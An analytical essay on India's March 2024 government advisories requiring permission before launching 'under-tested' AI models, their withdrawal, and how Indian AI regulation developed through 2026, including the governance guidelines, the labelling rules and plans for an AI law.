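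Vaishnaw offered a different exemption on the same day, saying that the advisory applied to models on social media platforms and not to people working on AI in areas such as healthcare or agriculture. Chandrasekhar's exemption depended on a company's size, while Vaishnaw's depended on its field. A large company with a medical chatbot therefore needed permission by Chandrasekhar's account but not by Vaishnaw's, and the reverse was true of a small social network with an untested model.

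The ministry had written neither exemption into the letter, which it addressed to "all intermediaries / platforms". Tripathy thought the posts helped show what the ministry intended but had no statutory effect. Desai welcomed the news about startups and asked for a definition based on revenue and number of users. The ministry did not supply one, and AZB & Partners note that it also left the clarifications out of the revised text.

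Hindustan Times found a further problem with the clarification. The only term in the rules similar to "significant platforms" was "significant social media intermediaries", which covers services that mainly let users interact with one another. If the clarification meant those services, it arguably exempted all chatbots, because people using ChatGPT or Gemini are interacting with a machine. That would include Gemini, whose answer about Modi had started the affair.

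On Friday 15 March, the day before the status reports were due, the ministry sent out the replacement advisory. It did not publish this version online either, according to a TechCrunch report that Slashdot excerpted in *India Drops Plan To Require Approval For AI Model Launches*.

According to Inc42, the revised text went to eight services from six companies: Meta's Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp; Twitter; Snap; the Indian social network ShareChat; Google with YouTube (on account of Gemini); and Microsoft with LinkedIn (on account of OpenAI). Microsoft's inclusion on account of OpenAI is odd, because it was an investor in OpenAI and did not run ChatGPT. Inc42 reports that Adobe, Ola's Krutrim and the Indian AI company Sarvam AI did not receive the letter.

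It is less certain who received the 1 March advisory. Business Today's *New advisory of MeitY* (2024) and Myind both report that the same eight had received it and the December advisory, but Hindustan Times listed Adobe among the recipients of the 1 March letter. Either the ministry shortened its list or one of the reports is mistaken.

The list of eight recipients includes no AI startup, which supports Chandrasekhar's claim that the ministry had large platforms in mind. But the letter's text covered everyone, and startup founders who read about it that weekend had no such list to check.

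### Why the ministry gave way

The ministry does not appear to have explained the change. The Indian Express' *Centre scraps requirement to seek its nod before launching 'untested' AI* attributed it to "intense backlash", and TechCrunch also linked it to the criticism from entrepreneurs and investors. AZB & Partners wrote only that it was "presumably due to industry concerns". The timing fits that explanation, and the government had reason to want the industry's goodwill because it launched the IndiaAI Mission that month, with an initial budget of about $1.3 billion over five years for computing power, models, data and skills.

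Criticism does not fully explain the timing of the withdrawal, because the loudest criticism came in the first weekend and the ministers responded on 4 March by defending the advisory. By the second week, the approaching deadline may have mattered more. Once the reports arrived, officials would have had to say whether Gemini and ChatGPT needed permission, and the ministry had announced no procedure for granting it. This is a guess, but it would explain why the withdrawal came on the last day before the reports were due. There is even less evidence that the legal objection was decisive. The ministers had already conceded that the advisory was not binding, and the ministry kept other instructions, such as the one on bias, that had no clearer basis in the rules.

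The advisory may also have resulted from another agency's influence rather than been the ministry's own idea, as an official suggested to Mohanty and Sahu. They add that the ministry favoured light regulation while other parts of the government wanted more. If the official was right, the ministry may have been glad of a reason to drop the clause. But the official is anonymous, the published account does not identify the agency, and the conversation took place after the letter had become an embarrassment, when people in the ministry had a motive to disown it. Chandrasekhar had also publicly defended the letter as the future of regulation, which he would not have needed to do if he had issued it reluctantly.

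There is no public record of any company applying for permission during the two weeks, or of the ministry granting or refusing it. This is only weak evidence that nobody applied, because the ministry kept no public register and a company could have written privately to the official who signed the letter. It is also unclear whether any recipient submitted a status report before the ministry stopped asking for one.

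## The lessons drawn, tested against Indian AI policy since

In *India's Nimble AI Approach* (2024), Karthik Nachiappan, a research fellow at the National University of Singapore, called the 1 March advisory "startling" and complained that its scope was unclear, but praised its quick withdrawal as a sign of "nimbleness and agility". In his view, the government wanted the economic benefits of AI, would leave companies to regulate themselves for now, and would act when problems appeared.

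Rohit Kumar, who had worried about slower product launches, concluded that the ministry should consult people before it acts and build safeguards into whatever it then requires. Apar Gupta was much more critical. He argued that the ministry had been governing by letter without legal authority, that it continued to do so after 15 March, and that it had retreated only where its demands hurt business.

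These readings are partly compatible, since a ministry that skips consultation will have more to correct afterwards, but they lead to different expectations. If Nachiappan was right, the ministry would have lost interest in permits and kept adjusting its policy as problems arose. If it took Kumar's advice, it would have published drafts and held comment periods. If Gupta was right, it would have sent more letters with a doubtful legal basis, on AI or other subjects.

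Nachiappan's evidence that the approach was working is thin. He cites the chip company Nvidia's partnerships with the Indian firms Reliance and Tata, but Nvidia announced those in September 2023, six months before India issued the advisory.

The government had also retreated quickly before. Sinha, writing before the withdrawal, compared the advisory to the draft National Encryption Policy of 2015, which would have made people keep readable copies of their encrypted messages for 90 days. He says the draft lasted a month, but the government published it in September 2015 and withdrew it only days later, on the 22nd. It had at least published that text as a draft and asked for comments, whereas the 2024 letter demanded immediate compliance. The same part of government had therefore issued and withdrawn an ill-considered text twice in nine years, and the second time it had skipped consultation.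 The quick withdrawals show some agility, but they don't suggest that the ministry had learned much from the first occasion.

### Away from permits

The cabinet approved the IndiaAI Mission on 7 March 2024, six days after the first letter and eight days before the second. A five-year spending programme takes more than a week to design, so the government was already planning to subsidise the kind of company that the first letter alarmed. The mission was therefore not a response to the startups' complaints.

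The subsidies became substantial. The *India AI Governance Guidelines* (2025) report that by the end of August 2025 the mission was offering startups and researchers more than 38,000 GPUs, the chips that train and run AI models, at reduced rates. It was also covering up to 25% of the computing costs of four startups building Indian foundation models, with 40% of that support given as grants and 60% in exchange for equity. A government that owns shares in AI developers has a reason to be wary of delaying their products and to be more lenient with them than with Google. That leniency would be a problem if the government ever required AI models to be licensed.

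Part of the mission's money went to safety. A written answer in the Rajya Sabha (2024), the upper house of Parliament, describes eight "Responsible AI" projects and work on self-assessment checklists for developers, a much lighter form of oversight than a permit.

The Guidelines came from a separate process that began before the advisory. A subcommittee set up on 9 November 2023 wrote a first report, which the ministry opened to public comment on 6 January 2025, according to Mondaq's *Report on AI Governance Guidelines*. The ministry later extended the comment deadline from 27 January to 27 February, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology closes consultation*. It received more than 2,500 submissions, and in July 2025 it appointed a new committee to review them and write the final text, which came out that November. The committee included Amlan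 Mohanty, who co-wrote the Carnegie India paper in which an official blamed another agency for the advisory.

The committee concluded that India did not need a separate AI law "at this stage". It wanted existing regulators, such as the central bank, to govern uses of AI in their own fields, and the government to leave the underlying technology unregulated. It also advised regulators to avoid "compliance-heavy requirements", such as mandatory approvals and licensing conditions. The government published this advice twenty months after demanding permits for "under-tested" AI.

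The committee does not mention the 2024 advisories, though its annexes include several pages on the law that already applies to AI. When it chose mandatory approvals as its example of what to avoid, it may have had in mind the permission clause or the European Union's AI Act, which it describes as imposing "stringent requirements". Its advice still allows regulators to require approvals where "deemed necessary". The committee does not explain who would make that judgement or on what evidence, beyond telling regulators to give priority to real and present harm.

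The Guidelines are not binding, as Mondaq's *AI Regulation in India* notes, so they could not have stopped the ministry from sending another letter like the first. Officials have not always described them accurately. In December 2025 the Press Information Bureau (2025), the government's press office, announced that the Guidelines "do not allow unrestricted deployment of high-risk AI systems", but a voluntary document cannot prohibit anything. In the same statement the office correctly called them "principle-based and not prescriptive", which is hard to reconcile with the first claim.

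On permits, the record favours Nachiappan, with one qualification. The subcommittee had been at work for nearly four months when the ministry sent the first advisory, and ministers had been promising light regulation, on and off, since 2023. Dropping the permission clause mostly returned policy to where it had been heading before the government's own detour, so it is hard to credit the government with adapting to experience.

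The Guidelines fill some of the gaps that made the permission clause unworkable. The committee gave India's new AI Safety Institute the job of testing systems and drafting standards, along with metrics and methods for checking compliance. In 2024 there was no such standard and no official body to apply one. The committee also considered whether a chatbot's maker is an intermediary. It thought that the immunity in section 79 probably did not cover many of the AI systems that produce or alter content, and recommended amending the IT Act to settle how the law classifies them. The government's answer to Parliament the following July was more cautious than the committee's position.

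### Labels become compulsory

Labelling, by contrast, went from a request to a legal duty. The March 2024 advisories asked for labels or permanent identifiers on synthetic content, and other agencies made similar requests over the following year, but none of these requests bound the platforms. CERT-In, the government's computer emergency response team, called for watermarks in November 2024, and the Election Commission advised political parties to label AI-generated material in January 2025, according to Mondaq's *AI Governance Guidelines*.

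The ministry published draft labelling rules for comment in October 2025, notified the final version on 10 February 2026, and brought it into force on 20 February. The rules cover sound, images and video created or altered with software so that they look or sound real. They exclude ordinary editing and, unlike the 2024 advisories, plain text, so a chatbot's text no longer needs a label just because someone might use it as misinformation.

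A service that lets people make such content has to label it prominently and, where technically feasible, embed permanent metadata or a unique identifier. Large social networks also have to ask users whether an upload is synthetic and use technical means to check the answer. If a user declares an AI-made video of a politician to be genuine, the network cannot rely on the declaration alone. These checks can fail because detection tools make mistakes, and the committee behind the Guidelines had warned that malicious users can get around watermarks.

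That committee had recommended that experts from government, industry and universities first develop standards for identifying AI-made content and test them rigorously. It scheduled common standards as a medium-term task. The ministry brought the rules into force quickly, about three months after the Guidelines appeared, which leaves platforms to work out much of the engineering themselves.

Still, this is roughly the procedure that Kumar and Gupta wanted. The ministry published a draft, took comments, and notified a rule under the IT Act that platforms can read and challenge in court. The rule's labelling duty is stronger than the advisory's. Starting with a draft rule in 2024 would have taken somewhat longer, but it could have avoided most of the confusion about what needed a label.

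The same amendments cut the deadline for removing content after a court order or government notice from 36 hours to three. Amnesty International's *Submission on Draft Amendments to the Information Technology* (2026) objects that such deadlines leave no time to consider the context of a post and encourage platforms to take down lawful speech to be safe. Consultation gave critics a chance to object, but it did not lead the ministry to adopt a gentler rule.

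### The letters continue

The ministry sent platforms further advisories about unlawful content in September 2024 and December 2025, the second on obscene material. The committee behind the Guidelines accepted the practice, listing advisories alongside technical standards and binding rules as instruments available to regulators. It asked only that regulators choose the least burdensome instrument that works. An advisory looks like the light option on that list, provided companies are free to ignore it.

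Morrison Foerster, an American law firm, describes the 2024 advisory as "the operative national guidance pending a bill" and lists among its requirements that untested models be "safe tested". Neither version of the advisory required testing, so a foreign company relying on this summary would be following a rule the ministry never wrote. Vaishnaw had talked about testing when he defended the first version, and some readers seem to have taken that as part of the text.

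A more serious case for Gupta's reading arose in summer 2026, though it did not involve AI. On 29 June, WhatsApp announced that it would let users adopt usernames. IAPP's *Notes from the Asia-Pacific region* reports that the ministry gave the company three days to explain why the feature should not lead to action under section 79 and the IT Rules, and asked it to delay the launch in India until the ministry had finished a consultation. Officials feared that criminals would exploit the feature. Telegram and Signal later received notices too.

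This closely resembles the permission clause. In both, the ministry asks a company to hold back a finished product and puts pressure on it by threatening its safe harbour. Section 79 gives the ministry no power to delay new features. The notice was better than the 2024 letter in some respects, since it concerned one identified feature and a specific danger, and the ministry tied the delay to a consultation. But three days is very little time for a company to answer, and the ministry told the company to stop before consulting people, which is the reverse of what Kumar had in mind.

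It also complicates the last part of Gupta's argument, that the ministry yields only when business interests suffer. Meta, which owns WhatsApp, is one of the largest businesses in India's internet market, and the ministry still wrote to it. In March 2024 the loudest complaints had come from Indian startups and their investors, whom the government was courting, and ministers quickly promised that startups were exempt. The events better fit a narrower claim, that the ministry backs down when its letters threaten the domestic companies it wants to encourage.

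Courts have also restrained the government in cases about speech. Amnesty International notes that in August 2021 the Bombay High Court suspended parts of the IT Rules that placed digital publishers under a complaints system with government oversight. The same court struck down the fact-check provision in 2024. Both were notified rules, which a court can suspend or strike down. A letter that the ministry itself calls non-binding is much harder to challenge in court. This is a good reason to take Gupta's complaint about the practice seriously, even if his explanation of the retreat is too simple.

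The draft Rule 3(4) of March 2026 would make the ministry's written advisories binding in practice by tying safe harbour to obeying them. The text Amnesty International quotes also covers orders, operating procedures, codes of practice and guidelines. The ministry took comments until 7 May, and AZB & Partners' *India AI Regulatory Tracker* (2026) still listed the rule as a draft in July.

Amnesty International asked the ministry to withdraw the amendments. It argues that executive letters do not go through Parliament or public consultation, and that the ministry could use them to get results that would otherwise need a formal order with procedural protections. It also notes that nothing in the draft requires the ministry to publish its advisories. The ministry published neither of its March 2024 advisories, and startups learned of their supposed duties from leaked copies. Under the proposed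 rule, a platform could lose its immunity for disobeying a document that its users and smaller competitors have never seen.

The draft would still improve on the 2024 letters. Each advisory would have to state its legal basis and define who must comply and what they must do, requirements that come close to some of the safeguards Kumar wanted. The weakness is that the ministry would decide in the first instance whether its own advisory was consistent with the Act, and a platform that disagreed would have to risk its safe harbour to get a court to decide.

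The committee behind the Guidelines recommended a "master circular" listing the rules that apply to AI, to make compliance easier. The draft could also make this guidance compulsory for intermediaries if the ministry addressed the circular to them and tied it to their due diligence duties.

The ministry used drafts and comment periods for the Guidelines and the labelling rules, as Kumar would have wished, but it is using the same process to propose that its future letters be binding without a draft or comment period. Gupta's prediction that the letters would continue has held up better than his account of why one was withdrawn.

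### A law after all

On 15 February 2026 the Press Information Bureau (2026) was still presenting the Guidelines as a choice of "innovation over restraint". By the summer, officials were talking about a law. S. Krishnan, the ministry's most senior civil servant, had signed the foreword to the Guidelines. *Govt weighs new AI law as evolving technology raises fresh concerns* (Kumar, 2026) reports that he said on 3 July that new rules under existing laws had been enough for the first problems with AI, such as deepfakes, but that "we may need to make a new law". He gave no date, saying only that "the time is getting right". Six days later, according to IAPP's *Notes from the Asia-Pacific region*, he said the government would begin talks with interested groups and start drafting.

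Nachiappan could reasonably claim this as support. The government had chosen not to legislate while the risks seemed manageable, the committee had left room for new laws as AI's capabilities grew, and officials changed their position when they thought the risks had changed. They also announced the change in advance and proposed to consult on it, which they had not done in March 2024.

The consultation has been slow to arrive. On 8 October Vaishnaw promised a paper within a month, which Hindustan Times' *India to release AI regulation consultation paper within a month* (2026) described as the foundation of a "techno-legal" framework. Indian officials often use this term, which means building legal requirements into the technology itself. For example, software can attach permanent metadata to an AI-made image automatically, so nobody has to remember to comply. The approach suits duties that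 an engineer can specify. It would not have helped with the advisory's term "unreliable", because someone has to decide how many errors are too many before software can enforce a limit.

Aryan (2026), in *India to release AI regulation consultation paper within 30 days, says Vaishnaw*, lists safety, a "human-first approach", retraining, inclusion and limits on harm as the consultation paper's themes, with industry playing a large part in carrying out the rules. None of this amounts to a permit requirement for AI models. The closest measure in Vaishnaw's plans was a list of approved companies that could bid for AI projects in government departments. As the customer for those projects, the government can choose its suppliers without claiming power over what the rest of the country uses.

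The minister's words suggest that the paper was at an early stage. "I will request the department to come out with a regulation-focused consultation paper", he said on 8 October, according to IANS's *Govt coming out with paper on AI regulations next month* (2026). If officials had not yet begun, finishing it in a month was optimistic. On 23 October Vaishnaw said that AI's risks now justified a law, and the consultation was still some weeks off, according to EconoTimes' *India Plans Public Consultation on AI Law in Coming Weeks* (2026).

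The paper had not appeared by 6 December, about a month after it was due. Hindustan Times' *MeitY cites developments in advanced AI models as consultation paper delayed* (2026) reported the ministry's explanation and linked the delay to worldwide concern about AI and encryption. Anthropic and OpenAI had said in a joint statement the day before that their unreleased models had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The news may well have given officials a reason to rethink a draft, but it cannot explain why they missed a deadline in early November.

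The danger also differs from the one that worried the ministry in 2024, when it wanted to screen models because they made mistakes. A model that can find flaws in encryption is dangerous because it works well, so a permit based on reliability would let it through. If the government now wants to see some models before their release, it will need to define them by what they can do and decide whether its own Guidelines would deem approval "necessary" in this case.
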